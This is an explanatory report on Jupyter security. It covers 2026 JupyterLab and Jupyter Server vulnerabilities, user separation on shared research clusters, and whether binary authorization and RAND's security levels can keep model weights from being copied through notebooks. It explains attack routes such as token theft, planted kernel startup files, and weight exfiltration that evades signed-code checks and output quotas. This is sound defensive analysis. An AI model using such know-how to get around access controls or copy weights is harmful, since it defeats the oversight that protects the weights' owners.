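None of the advisories published in 2026 describes a forged signature. Attackers don't need to forge one if they can get harmful content past the sanitiser or into a part of Jupyter that doesn't use it.

JupyterLab lets authors put buttons that run JupyterLab commands in a document. The sanitiser allowed the two HTML attributes this feature uses, and JupyterLab acted on a click anywhere in the page without checking whether the button belonged to its own interface. An attack through saved output therefore needed only a button with a command attached, with no script for the sanitiser to remove. This is CVE-2026-42557, the one-click flaw that OSV rated at 9.6. MITRE's *CVE-2026-42557* (2026), the official record, lists JupyterLab before 4.5.7 and Notebook from 7.0.0 up to 7.5.5 as affected.

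OSV's entry adds that a Markdown file, a simple formatted-text document, could contain the same kind of button. It also describes a longer attack in which the victim clicks several buttons in a particular order and gives the page access to the clipboard. This could give the attacker a terminal, which may have wider access than the kernels do. The longer attack works only in Chromium-based browsers, such as Chrome. Ordinary users had no workaround before the fix. The fixed versions include a setting that turns off command buttons in documents, and an organisation whose staff often open outside notebooks would lose little by using it.

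Daniel Teixeira of NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks software to find its weaknesses, reported a related flaw, CVE-2026-40171. GCVE's *GHSA-rch3-82jr-f9w9* (2026) dates the advisory to April 30. The attack combined a command button with JupyterLab's help feature to steal the victim's token with one click. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-40171* (2026) lists Notebook 7.0.0 to 7.5.5 and JupyterLab up to 4.5.6 as affected, and describes the result of the theft as a complete takeover of the session. A victim of the other flaw would see the unexpected code running, but someone with a stolen token and a network route to the server could work without anything appearing in the victim's window. How much a stolen token allows depends on how the server identifies its users.

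Jupyter Server can convert a notebook into a plain web page for reading or downloading. Under CVE-2026-44727, it served that page from Jupyter's own web address without telling the browser to isolate the page's scripts, and the conversion tool doesn't sanitise outputs by default. A script in a saved output could therefore run with the reader's login, apparently whether or not the notebook was trusted. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44727* (2026) lists all versions before 2.20.0 as affected.

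Published severity scores for this flaw range from medium to critical. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44727*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 5.4 on version 3 of the CVSS scale and 9.3 on version 4. The gap seems to come from different assumptions about damage rather than from the change of version. According to the score components reproduced in ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2026-10135-1*, the 5.4 is based on limited damage to the confidentiality and integrity of data and none to the availability of the system, while the 9.3 is based on serious damage to all three. GitLab also assumed serious damage to all three and scored the flaw 9.0 on version 3.1.

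The higher scores fit better, because the flaw's description includes running code in a kernel. An administrator who fixes only flaws above 7 on the older scale might have put this one off, depending on which database their scanning software used. All these scores assume the attacker has an ordinary account on the system, which is a small obstacle on a server that a whole department uses.

Two flaws published in August did not involve saved outputs. In one, CVE-2026-73415, the harmful file was an SVG image, which can contain scripts. The victim had to open it in JupyterLab's image viewer and then again in a new browser tab. According to Red Hat's *Bug 2514936 (CVE-2026-73415)* (2026), JupyterLab withdrew the image's temporary address too early, which let the image run scripts as part of the Jupyter site.

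In CVE-2026-73417, a crafted settings file could contain code because JupyterLab didn't properly check two page-margin settings before inserting them into the page. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, describes two ways the file could reach a victim. The victim could import it, or an attacker with access to a shared settings folder could put it there for JupyterLab to apply automatically. The second is more worrying for a research group that shares an installation, because a colleague wouldn't have to choose to open anything. OSV's *CVE-2026-73417* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS version 4 score of 8.6.

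| Flaw | Harmful content | What the victim does | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42557 | Saved output or Markdown file | Clicks a button | JupyterLab before 4.5.7; Notebook 7.0.0 to 7.5.5 | JupyterLab 4.5.7; Notebook 7.5.6 |
| CVE-2026-40171 | Content of a notebook | Clicks what looks like a normal control | JupyterLab up to 4.5.6; Notebook 7.0.0 to 7.5.5 | JupyterLab 4.5.7; Notebook 7.5.6 |
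| CVE-2026-44727 | Saved output in a converted notebook | Views the converted page | Jupyter Server before 2.20.0 | Jupyter Server 2.20.0 |
| CVE-2026-73415 | SVG image | Opens it in the viewer, then in a new tab | JupyterLab before 4.5.10; 4.6.0 and 4.6.1 | JupyterLab 4.5.10 and 4.6.2 |
| CVE-2026-73417 | Settings file | Imports it, or uses a shared settings folder | JupyterLab 3.3.0 to 4.5.9; 4.6.0 and 4.6.1 | JupyterLab 4.5.10 and 4.6.2 |

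A team that wanted protection from all five had to update JupyterLab after the April advisory, Jupyter Server in June, and JupyterLab again in August. Version numbers alone are not enough to check that everyone is protected. Debian, a Linux distribution, added the August image-viewer fix to its own package of JupyterLab 4.4.10, so a copy with an older number may be safe. Users of JupyterLab Desktop, which packages the software as an ordinary application, waited longer. Jupyter released version 4.6.2-1 after a two-year gap, with a fix for another flaw that leaked the server's token after one click in an untrusted notebook.

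Another cross-site scripting flaw in JupyterLab, CVE-2021-32797, dates from 2021. In 2024, Jupyter fixed two flaws that researchers had reported through a bug bounty programme, sponsored by the European Commission, that pays people for finding flaws. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (Jiang, Pressato and colleagues, 2025) cites CVE-2024-43805, which allowed cross-site scripting when a user opened a malicious notebook.

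More flaws of this kind seem likely, because the sanitiser can only remove what its developers recognise as dangerous, and JupyterLab keeps gaining features that respond to page content. When the developers added command buttons, for example, a harmless-looking attribute became a way to run code. The trust signature can't prevent such attacks, because the server uses it only to decide whether a notebook is trusted, and these attacks work from untrusted notebooks.

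### The 2025 study of Jupyter bugs

Jiang and colleagues investigated where bugs and security flaws occur in the notebook ecosystem. They started with the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects labelled as Jupyter notebooks and removed those that were inactive or weren't software development, leaving 376 projects with 8,647 notebooks. They added 1,038 popular notebooks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions.

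They looked for security flaws in the software that runs notebooks. They collected 40,962 commits (recorded changes to code) from all 156 open-source projects of the organisations behind JupyterHub, Jupyter Server and JupyterLab. A keyword search of the commit messages reduced these to 400. They then asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, to match each message to a standard list of dangerous software weaknesses, and checked the matches by hand, which left 62 commits.

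The largest group, with 19 commits, repaired protections that were missing or didn't work. Fourteen of these dealt with cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send requests to the notebook server. Another 17 commits concerned access control, 12 the handling of a resource over its lifetime, 8 poor coding practice, and one each control flow and error handling. Only 4 were in the category that includes cross-site scripting, the kind of flaw that trust signatures and sanitising are meant to prevent.

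These numbers measure how often something was repaired, not how dangerous it was. One serious flaw may need a single commit, while a troublesome protection may need fixing many times. The method would also miss security fixes with vague commit messages, and the researchers excluded messages of more than 1,000 characters to filter out automated commits. Still, the 60 numbered vulnerability reports they collected for 2015 to 2024 support the same conclusion, since most of those rated high or critical involved web or access-control problems. The number of reports mentioning Jupyter notebooks in the US vulnerability database doubled between 2023 and 2024. That may be partly because more people were looking for flaws, as happened with the European bug bounty.

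Jiang and colleagues found no security issues in the notebooks themselves, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about the server software. They searched the notebooks for ordinary programming bugs and examined 230 of these by hand to build a classification. The most common causes were wrong file paths or library versions, wrongly shaped data, and misused functions from other software. Popular public projects are also an unlikely place to find a notebook with a malicious saved output, since an attacker would more likely send one to a chosen victim. The study supports the view that most known weaknesses are in the deployment software, but it can't show how often people receive harmful notebooks.

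According to the study's introduction, the 2022 ransomware attack on Jupyter demanded payment from users, but Aqua, one of the study's sources, saw no ransom note.

A few of the commits deliberately made the software less strict. One silenced a warning about unencrypted connections on single-user servers, because encryption certificates are hard to set up on a personal machine. Jiang and colleagues accept that this makes sense on a laptop but warn against carrying such settings over to a public server. They conclude that notebook infrastructure is not intended for large-scale or security-critical use. That is a fair description of the original single-user design, but 62 commits are not enough to establish the broader claim, and JupyterHub exists to serve many users.

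## What happens when many researchers run kernels on one cluster?

On a research cluster, a kernel may run on the same machine as other users' programs. Jupyter's message signing keeps those users from running code in the kernel, but by default they can still read its output. People who share an account have no protection from each other, and the system's logs record them as the same user.

### Login nodes, compute nodes and the local user

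A researcher connects to a cluster through a login node, a machine meant for editing files and preparing work. Heavy computation happens on compute nodes, which often have graphics processors. To use a compute node, the researcher submits a job to the scheduler, commonly Slurm, which decides when and where each job runs. The job may wait in a queue before it starts. The nodes usually share a file system, so the researcher's home directory is available on every machine.

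*HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how the supercomputing centre at MIT Lincoln Laboratory separates its users from one another. Prout and colleagues write that the users of a research cluster often come from several organisations with different rules, and that nearly all of them write code although few are trained programmers. Much of that code is a first version with bugs and no security. The centre decided that teaching everyone to write safer programs was unrealistic, partly because a university gets new students every autumn, so it built the separation into the cluster. In May 2020, break-ins forced supercomputing centres in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom offline, which disrupted research on COVID-19.

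Jupyter's assumption of a local user fails on a shared cluster. A server that accepts connections only from its own machine is limited to its owner on a laptop, but on a login node with fifty people working on it, all fifty can connect. Running a server can also be difficult for its owner. Milligan notes that some users can only submit scripts and can't log in to a compute node, and that a centre may require its own central login. Users can often work around these obstacles, but he found the procedure so complicated that only sophisticated and motivated people managed it.

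### How a program reaches a kernel

The notebook server normally picks the five ports in a kernel's connection file at random from those that are free. The default address is the one every computer uses for itself, so programs on other machines can't connect to the kernel.

Jupyter's command-line console connects to running kernels by reading the connection file, so the file's permissions are as important as a password. Debian's *File*, a listing of the code that writes the connection file, has a comment warning that the file's secrets "would let others execute arbitrary code as you". The code restricts the file to its owner and tries to set the folder so that other users can't delete the file.

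Each message to the kernel has a header, a copy of the header of any message it responds to, some metadata, and the content, which includes the code when the message is a request to run a cell. The sender joins these four parts end to end and calculates a signature:

s = HMAC-SHA256(k, header + parent header + metadata + content)

Here k is the key from the connection file. The kernel repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the result doesn't match. Jupyter also uses this calculation for trust signatures, with a different key.

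Signing proves that the sender had the key and that nobody changed the four signed parts of the message on the way, but it doesn't show which person sent it. Jupyter's messaging specification puts a username in each header so that colleagues using one kernel can see who did what, but the sending program fills in that name, and anyone with the key can write a different one. The signature also doesn't cover the raw binary data that some extensions attach to messages. If the key in the connection file is empty, Jupyter doesn't check signatures.

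Signing also doesn't encrypt the kernel's broadcasts, so another user on the node who listens to them could read a researcher's prompts and results, and any password the code printed.

### Encryption and local sockets

Jupyter Client, the library that manages kernels, added encryption for kernel traffic in version 8.9 but leaves it off by default. It uses CurveZMQ, an encryption scheme for the ZeroMQ messaging library. When encryption is on, the kernel's connection file holds a pair of encryption keys as well as the signing key. If a program doesn't have the kernel's public key, the kernel drops its connection attempt before sending any data.

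An administrator who turns on encryption must choose between two settings. With "auto", Jupyter encrypts the traffic of kernels that declare support and starts the others without encryption, so older kernels still work but encryption isn't guaranteed. With "required", it refuses to start a kernel that doesn't declare support. According to Jupyter's documentation, the standard Python kernel handles encryption automatically from version 7.3 onward.

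Kernel encryption is new enough to cause some trouble. According to Jupyter's release notes, version 8.9.1 of the client fixed a bug in restarting encrypted kernels. Jupyter's *Changelog* shows that Jupyter Server added a switch for encryption in version 2.20.0, which also fixed the flaw in notebook conversion. Debian lists Jupyter Client 8.6.3, so a cluster that installed that package wouldn't have the feature.

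An older and simpler remedy is to have Jupyter connect the server and the kernel through local sockets, which appear as files on the machine, instead of network ports. The operating system then applies ordinary file permissions, so other users can't connect. JupyterHub's *Security Overview* recommends this setting to administrators whose users don't trust each other. It works only when the server and kernel run on the same machine, as they usually do.

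### Two users on one node

Suppose Lena and Omar, the colleagues who exchanged a notebook earlier, have separate accounts, and the scheduler has put their jobs on the same compute node. Omar can't read Lena's connection file, so he can't run code in her kernel. He can reach her notebook server because it listens on the same machine, but he needs her token to get in.

If Lena has turned off the token because she thinks nobody else can connect, Omar can open her server and run any code as Lena. The scheduler and the operating system would record the process under Lena's account, since her server started it. The notebook server's log would show a request from the local machine, which could have come from either of them.

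Linux also lets users see each other's running programs by default, including the full command that started each one. If Lena includes her token in that command, Omar can read it. The MIT centre hides other users' programs, and this was already protecting its machines when a flaw in Slurm became public in 2020.

The centre also stopped putting different users' jobs on the same compute node. Once Lena's job starts on a node, only her other jobs can join it. Many people still share the login nodes, so the centre hides users' programs from one another on every node. Users can open SSH connections only to compute nodes where they have a job running. That would hinder malware such as the Qubitstrike script, which tried to log in to every machine its victim had connected to. An intruder with Lena's account could still submit jobs in her name.

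These measures leave the network ports open to anyone who shares a node. *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2016) describes how the centre closed that gap. When one program tries to connect to another, the firewall holds the first packet and looks up which user owns each program. It accepts the connection if the owners are the same, if the connecting user belongs to the listening program's main group, or if the connection is to a system service. The firewall also checks connections within a single machine, so Omar couldn't listen to Lena's kernel even if its traffic weren't encrypted.

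The firewall did not noticeably slow large transfers, since it checks only the start of a connection. Opening thousands of short connections took about 90% longer, and even longer with eight or more threads. A kernel keeps the same few connections open for hours, so the firewall should slow notebook users only slightly.

### A shared kernel or a shared account

Suppose Lena has loaded a model that fills a graphics processor, and she gives Omar access to her kernel so that he doesn't need to load a second copy. Omar's cells now run under Lena's account. They can read her files, use her credentials, and change or delete her variables. The operating system attributes everything they do to Lena. The kernel's messages include an identifier for each client, so a program that recorded them could separate Omar's requests from hers, as long as neither client sent a false identifier.

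A team may instead run its notebooks under a service account, which belongs to a project rather than a person. All the connection files then have the same owner, so every member can read them and use Jupyter's normal tools to run code in any colleague's kernel. Local sockets and MIT's firewall don't prevent this, because both check the account. Encryption doesn't either, because the keys are in the connection file. Someone who steals one member's access to the account can control every kernel the team is running.

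The system's records of what ran show only the service account. If members have to log in under their own names before switching to it, the login records narrow down who was active, but they can't distinguish between two people working at the same time.

The MIT centre lets teams share data without sharing an identity. Each approved project has a group, and one or more "data stewards", usually the project's leaders, decide who belongs to it. Members can read the group's files from their own accounts. Lena can also start a web service under the project's group, and the firewall will then let the other members connect. Code they run through her notebook server still runs as Lena, so project groups solve the problem for files but not for shared kernels.

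### Open home directories and startup folders

Many clusters let users decide who can read their files. If Lena makes her home directory readable to everyone, her connection files keep their own stricter permissions, but Omar may be able to read her notebooks, results and scripts. Reading them doesn't let him run code as Lena unless one contains a login, such as a server token she saved in a script. The logs would then record whatever he did with it as Lena's activity.

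A folder that other people can write to is more dangerous. Each kernel has a small file containing the command that starts it. According to Jupyter's guide for kernel authors, Jupyter looks for these files in the user's home directory before the system's folders. Someone who can change the file for Lena's kernel can choose what runs the next time she opens a notebook. IPython, which the standard Python kernel uses, also runs the scripts in its startup folder whenever a kernel starts.

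In both cases the code runs as Lena, possibly weeks after the change, when the person who made it isn't logged in. Process records would list only Lena, so finding that person would require a record of who changed the file. Teams can create the same problem by accident if they install Python packages in a shared folder where every member can write, because any member can then change a library that the others load.

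The MIT centre controls these permissions itself. The administrator account owns each home directory, so Lena can't open hers to other people. The centre also modified Linux so ordinary users can't make any file accessible to everyone on the system. Support staff have a separate tool for publishing material everybody needs, such as datasets and AI models. These restrictions prevent accidents, but they don't protect Lena from members of her own project group who can write to a shared folder.

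### JupyterHub

JupyterHub, the Jupyter project's own tool for serving many users, logs people in and starts a separate notebook server for each of them. Users all visit the same web address, where a proxy receives their requests. If a user has no server running, the proxy passes the request to the hub. The hub's authenticator checks the user's identity, and its spawner starts a server. From then on, the proxy sends that user's requests straight to their server, which checks with the hub that the person connecting has permission.

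In the simplest installation, the authenticator accepts the usernames and passwords of the machine's own accounts, and the spawner runs all the servers on that machine. The Littlest JupyterHub, a small version of the software, creates a new account for each user and adds a prefix to the name, according to its *Security Considerations*. Without the prefix, someone who registered as "root" could take over the administrator account.

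A cluster needs a different spawner, because notebooks should run on compute nodes. Milligan's team in Minnesota wrote BatchSpawner, which submits each notebook server to the scheduler as a job, and the JupyterHub developers later adopted it. Users choose one of four job types from a menu. In the service's first ten months, 113 people started 441 sessions and waited an average of 39 seconds for a server. Users log in through the institute's existing system instead of a JupyterHub login page.

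Giving each user a separate server doesn't fully isolate users from each other. JupyterHub's developers designed it for modest groups of "semi-trusted" people, and by default it puts everyone's server under one web address. Browsers isolate websites by address, so they treat all these servers as one site. If Lena's browser opened a page from Omar's server, the page's scripts could act with Lena's login. By default, JupyterHub lets only a server's owner view its pages, which prevents the obvious form of this attack. Administrators can also give each user a separate subdomain (a different first part of the web address). Without separate subdomains, the developers don't guarantee that users are protected from each other.

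JupyterHub also sends traffic between the proxy, hub and notebook servers unencrypted by default. An option encrypts these connections, but according to JupyterHub's documentation, it doesn't cover the traffic between a server and its kernels.

The strongest objection is that the hub, in the simplest installation, runs as root, the account that controls the whole machine, so that it can start a server under each person's account. A flaw in one person's notebook server exposes that person's account, but a flaw in a hub running as root could expose everyone's. The San Diego Supercomputer Center decided that running JupyterHub as root on a login node with thousands of user accounts was too risky, and its policies did not allow it.

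Other centres have moved the hub off the login node. *Deploying Jupyter Notebooks at scale on XSEDE resources for Science Gateways* (Zonca and Sinkovits, 2018) describes a hub on a separate virtual machine that submits jobs to Comet, then one of San Diego's supercomputers. When a job starts, the compute node opens an SSH tunnel back to the hub, so the node doesn't need to accept outside connections. NERSC, the national computing centre at Lawrence Berkeley, runs JupyterHub as a set of small services on Spin, its container platform, and starts the notebook servers on its supercomputers. According to *The LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (2022), 2,163 people used Jupyter there in 2021. That was twice as many as three years earlier, and most of the centre's active users.

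A hub on a separate machine doesn't need root on the cluster, but it still needs some way to submit jobs for its users. An attacker who took over the hub could probably submit jobs too, so using a separate machine limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

### San Diego's Satellite proxy

The San Diego centre looked for something smaller than JupyterHub. Its staff had found people starting notebooks from the command line with the default settings, often on the login nodes, which slowed those machines for everyone. The connections were unencrypted, so anyone listening on the network could have stolen the notebook's address and password. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (Thomas, Kandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the service the centre built in response. Satellite is a reverse proxy, a web server that receives requests from outside and forwards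 them to machines that outsiders can't reach. It has been in production since autumn 2020.

A user launches a notebook by running a script called start-jupyter on a login node. The script requests a token from Satellite, which creates one for that notebook alone. The token is a few ordinary words joined by hyphens, and it forms the first part of the notebook's web address. The script prints the address, which the user can open immediately, although no notebook is available there yet.

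The script then stores the token where the job can read it and submits the job to the scheduler. While the job waits in the queue, the web page can show its status. The staff added the status display after finding that users couldn't tell a long wait from a failed job.

When the job starts on a compute node, it launches the notebook server, finds the server's port, and sends the token and port to Satellite. Satellite records that requests for this address should go to that port on the machine that sent the token. The notebook soon replaces the waiting page. Satellite deletes the record after a set period, which can't exceed the cluster's maximum job length.

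The token links a web address to a job, but Satellite can't use it to identify the person at the browser, so anyone who learns the address can reach the notebook's login page. The address is a weak secret because a browser usually reveals a site's name to the network when it looks it up. The notebook server therefore still needs its own password or token to keep strangers out.

Each notebook has its own subdomain so that, as JupyterHub's developers explain, the browser treats two users' notebooks as different sites and one can't easily obtain the other's login cookies. The San Diego staff were also worried about phishing, because a user could put up a fake login page at an address that looks official. They recommend clearly labelling the address as user content and preferably keeping it outside the institution's own domain. Their example address includes the words "user content" but ends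 in the centre's own name, so it follows only the first part of this advice.

Satellite accepts requests to create or redeem tokens only from inside the cluster. It forwards traffic only to machines on the internal network, and never to the low-numbered ports reserved for system services. These rules stop people from using it as a general relay to other sites.

Traffic between the user's browser and Satellite is encrypted, but Satellite forwards it to the compute node as plain text. Thomas and colleagues argue that this adds little risk because the same internal network already carries users' home directories unencrypted. This is true of their cluster, where anyone able to listen on that network could read the files anyway. But on a cluster that encrypts its storage traffic, the plain-text connection would be the weak point, and it carries the notebook's password as well as its contents.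 The team said it planned to explore encrypting this step too.

### Why users chose the insecure way

Before Satellite, the San Diego centre ran a campaign about the risks to persuade users to protect their own notebooks, and offered two ways to do it. Users could create an encryption certificate themselves, but browsers don't trust such certificates, and many users weren't willing to do the work. They could also send the traffic through an SSH tunnel, which is secure, but they had to find the notebook's port and configure the tunnel correctly, sometimes with a second tunnel through a login node. Some firewalls also cut the connection after a minute or two without activity.

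Neither method caught on. Thomas and colleagues report that if a centre asks users to do extra work by hand, "they will do the easy insecure thing they've always done". Satellite was their attempt to make the secure way easy. More than 60 people used it in a class in summer 2020, and the staff say users generally find it easy.

This finding comes from staff experience. The paper doesn't include counts of how many people ignored the advice or how many insecure notebooks remained after Satellite arrived. But the MIT centre reached the same conclusion separately. It once required people who shared a web application through its portal to set up encryption and check certificates in the application itself, then dropped the requirement as "not a practical expectation". Together, the two accounts are fairly good evidence that a protection that relies on each researcher's effort will fail for many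 of them.

### The MIT portal compared

*MIT SuperCloud Portal Workspace* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2017) describes a proxy that does the same job as Satellite but also authenticates users. When a user logs in to a web portal and presses a button, the portal submits a notebook server to the scheduler as a job under that user's account. It then fetches the notebook's token from the compute node and shows a link. Before forwarding a request, the portal checks that the logged-in user owns the notebook server's process or belongs to the process's main group. If Lena sent Omar her link, it wouldn't work for him unless she had started the server under a group they share.

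The check made the notebook's own token unnecessary, but the centre kept it, mainly in case a future version of Jupyter stopped supporting servers without one. The notebook page took about 4.5 seconds to load through the portal and 3.4 seconds directly, and users told the centre that the delay was acceptable.

The MIT centre rejected JupyterHub for a reason similar to San Diego's. It didn't want to vet and monitor another service that could act as any user. Its portal could already do this, so rejecting JupyterHub avoided a second such service but didn't remove the risk. Satellite doesn't need that power, because users submit jobs from their own accounts. But Satellite can't verify that the person at the browser submitted the job. If Lena's address and password leaked, someone else could use her notebook, and the scheduler would still list the job under her name. Satellite would have no other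 name to record.

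## Can a rule that only approved programs may read weights cover a notebook?

The clusters described above mostly decide access by account, so whoever controls Lena's account can read whatever she can read. Binary authorization also checks the program, and lets it reach a protected resource, such as model weights, only if a second person has reviewed it and a trusted build system has signed it. This works well for an ordinary training job, but in a notebook the rule approves the Python interpreter without checking the code that a researcher then types into it. The strictest published guidance therefore bans interactive coding next to the weights.

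### A training job under binary authorization

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* is the reference description of such a system, as it stood in May 2024. Borg is the software that runs Google's jobs across its machines. Google built the check against insider risk, from dishonest employees and from outsiders using an employee's stolen login, so that nobody acting alone could reach user data or other sensitive information. The same method can protect a file of weights.

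Suppose Lena wants to train an existing model further on new data. She submits a training script to the company's code repository, and Omar reads and approves it. A build system then turns the source code into a program and packages it in a container image. Lena can't tamper with the build, because it runs in a locked-down environment isolated from the staff who use it. The build system also issues a signed certificate, called provenance, that lists the source code, the other software that went into the build, the build settings and a digest of the finished program, which would reveal any later change to it.

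The job runs under a service identity, an account for a program instead of a person, and only that identity may read the weights. When Lena submits the job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy for that identity. By default, Google requires that the image be traceable to readable source code in the repository, and that the job's configuration has gone through the same review as the code. Lena therefore can't change a command-line setting, such as the folder where the job saves its results, without a second person's approval. If the job passes the check, the controller gives it a cryptographic certificate, which the job presents to the storage service to fetch the weights. If it fails the check, Borg refuses to start it, even though Lena is allowed to submit jobs.

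A company can also keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to the approved program. The system holding the key then needs proof of what the requesting machine is running, which is called workload attestation. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe how this should work for AI accelerators, the graphics processors and similar chips that run large models. As the chip starts, it measures the built-in software it loads. It signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer placed in the hardware, so someone who controls the surrounding computer can't forge the result. An attestation system that also measures the container image can apply a simple rule:

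release the key only if the signature on m is valid and m is in A

Here m is the measurement and A is the list of approved measurements.

Google Cloud sells a public version of binary authorization, in which an "attestation" is a signed statement that an image has passed a step of the software pipeline, such as the build or the security scan. The service checks these statements when someone deploys the image. These attestations describe how the company made the image, unlike a hardware attestation, which describes what a machine has loaded.

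### The same job with a notebook

Now suppose Lena's image contains Jupyter, Python and the usual machine-learning libraries instead of a training script. Omar finds nothing wrong with it, the build system signs it, and the controller issues the certificate. Lena opens a notebook, and its kernel loads the weights.

Every cell she then types reaches the kernel as text in a message. The signature stays valid because no file in the image changes, and the controller doesn't repeat its check because no new job starts. If a cell copies the model to another file, the storage service's log shows only that an approved program read the weights. Google reviews command-line settings because they can change what a program does. A cell is in effect a setting of unlimited length that arrives after the review.

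Attestation has the same gap. Let S₀ be the state of the kernel when it starts and c₁, c₂ and so on be the cells Lena runs. Each cell changes the state:

Sₙ = run(cₙ, Sₙ₋₁)

The measurement m covers the software that produced S₀, but not the cells. If Lena computes an average in one notebook and Omar copies the whole model in another, their images give the same m. Google's systems also check running jobs at least once a day, but they compare each job with the current policy for its image and configuration, so both notebooks would pass again.

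Measuring the kernel's memory later wouldn't help, since almost every cell changes it and nobody could list the approved values in advance. The server could add a digest of each cell to a running measurement, but this would only record the text the kernel received, and a cell can download and run code that isn't in that text.

Attesting the image is still worthwhile because it can prove that a notebook server started with a patched version of the software and with its login check switched on. A key service that required this proof would have denied keys to a server running the vulnerable version of Marimo, and it would also deny them to a researcher's laptop.

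Google acknowledges that human review before deployment doesn't suit iterative development of machine-learning code or high-frequency data analysis. It says it uses "alternative controls" in these cases but doesn't describe them. Jobs without access to sensitive data can run under looser policies, so a notebook that works on a small public model isn't a problem. The exception to human review matters when a notebook can read the valuable data the rule was meant to protect.

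### What RAND's security levels ask

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, is the most influential guidance on protecting weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND presents the levels as benchmarks for calibration, not as a compliance standard.

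| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main demands on access to weights | What this leaves for a notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control and an access log | Raw access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers; logs of all sensitive interactions | Raw access on a server |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Reviewed functions, capped output, or an isolated network | Arbitrary code, if output is capped or the network is isolated |
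| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Audited, signed code in protected hardware; only allowlisted applications | Probably no raw access |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network or a sealed device | At most, work in person inside the isolated network |

RAND's rules change most for notebooks at the third level. From that level up, even authorised users may not read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. RAND notes that "popular software for debugging and interpretability research" breaks this rule by giving full access to the weights. Notebooks that load a model into a kernel and attach hooks to it break it in the same way.

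RAND offers three alternatives. Researchers can call functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. They can run arbitrary code on a machine that strictly limits how much data comes out. Or they can work without restrictions on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. The last two allow notebooks because they restrict what data can get out, without requiring anyone to review every line of code.

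As example limits for capped output, RAND suggests letting out less than 1% of the size of the weights per year in total, and giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. These limits conflict for a model of 1 terabyte, because the total limit would be 10 gigabytes a year and a single researcher's quota comes to 12. RAND also advises assuming that a thief will settle for a compressed copy with 4 bits per weight, which takes up 250 gigabytes if the original uses 16 bits. One researcher would need about 21 years to remove that copy, whereas 50 accounts together would need five months. The quota therefore protects a model of this size much better against one dishonest researcher than against an attacker who controls many accounts. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about output limits in general, with some considering them very useful and others thinking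 them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

At the fourth level, RAND asks for confidential computing, in which a protected area of the processor holds the decryption key and runs only audited, signed code. It also asks for strict allowlisting, so that only trusted applications may run. An allowlist that included Python would have the same gap as binary authorization, but RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review anyway because they depend on so much other software.

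At the fifth level, RAND expects some interpretability research to happen on a completely isolated network, where people work in person and never alone. RAND doesn't explain how a researcher there would write new code for the weights while also meeting the fourth level's requirement for audited, signed code.

### The 2026 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues answer that question with a ban. Their preliminary draft, version 0.1, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach RAND's fifth security level by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the resources of about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

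The draft puts the weights of the most capable models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a network that already has no outside connections. Training, inference and interpretability work that needs the weights all happen inside these enclaves. "Interactive coding environments are prohibited", and all code must pass testing and be signed before it enters. A notebook with the model loaded in its kernel falls under the ban.

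Thiergart and colleagues still allow code that hasn't had a full human review to run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with few privileges, mainly for experiments that AI models write and run themselves. Less risky models can also stay outside the enclaves. A researcher could therefore keep a notebook for a smaller model, or perhaps for results that approved code had already extracted from the large one.

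Thiergart and colleagues argue in their draft that signing each piece of code isn't enough. Programs that run on an accelerator consist of many small operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and someone could arrange approved operations in an order that leaks the weights, which they call a composition attack. To prevent this, the chip's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or developers could merge operations into larger programs and check each one as a whole. Both remedies make improvisation harder still, since a researcher trying out an idea is mostly putting familiar operations in a new order. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of such mechanisms for training, inference and interpretability as an open question.

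The ban is a proposal for the most dangerous models and the strongest attackers, and it is a poor guide to current practice. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Security Level 5, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach it. According to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers at AI laboratories sometimes still keep weights on their own research hardware and laptops.

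RAND's newer report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), sets out five levels of protection for the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, rather than for the weights. It notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of this knowledge away. A notebook displays a method, its code and its results together, so a rule about which programs may read the weights would do little to protect the research.

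### The Linux script checks

Linux controls which files may run as programs, but an interpreter can run a script that Linux would have refused. If a user starts a script directly, Linux checks whether the script file may run. If the user types "python" followed by the script's name, Linux checks whether Python may run and treats the script as data for Python to read.

In January 2025, Linus Torvalds merged a partial remedy by Mickaël Salaün for Linux 6.14, according to the Linux *History log*. It includes a check called AT_EXECVE_CHECK, which lets an interpreter find out whether Linux would allow a file to run, without running it. An interpreter should run only files that pass the check if SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE is set, and should refuse commands a user types in if SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE is set.

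Salaün (2024) explains in *security*, the note accompanying the code, that whatever prepares a user's session or container should switch these settings on. This doesn't require administrator rights, and every process started from there inherits the settings. A cluster could therefore switch them on in the script that launches a notebook server, and the server's kernels and terminals would inherit them.

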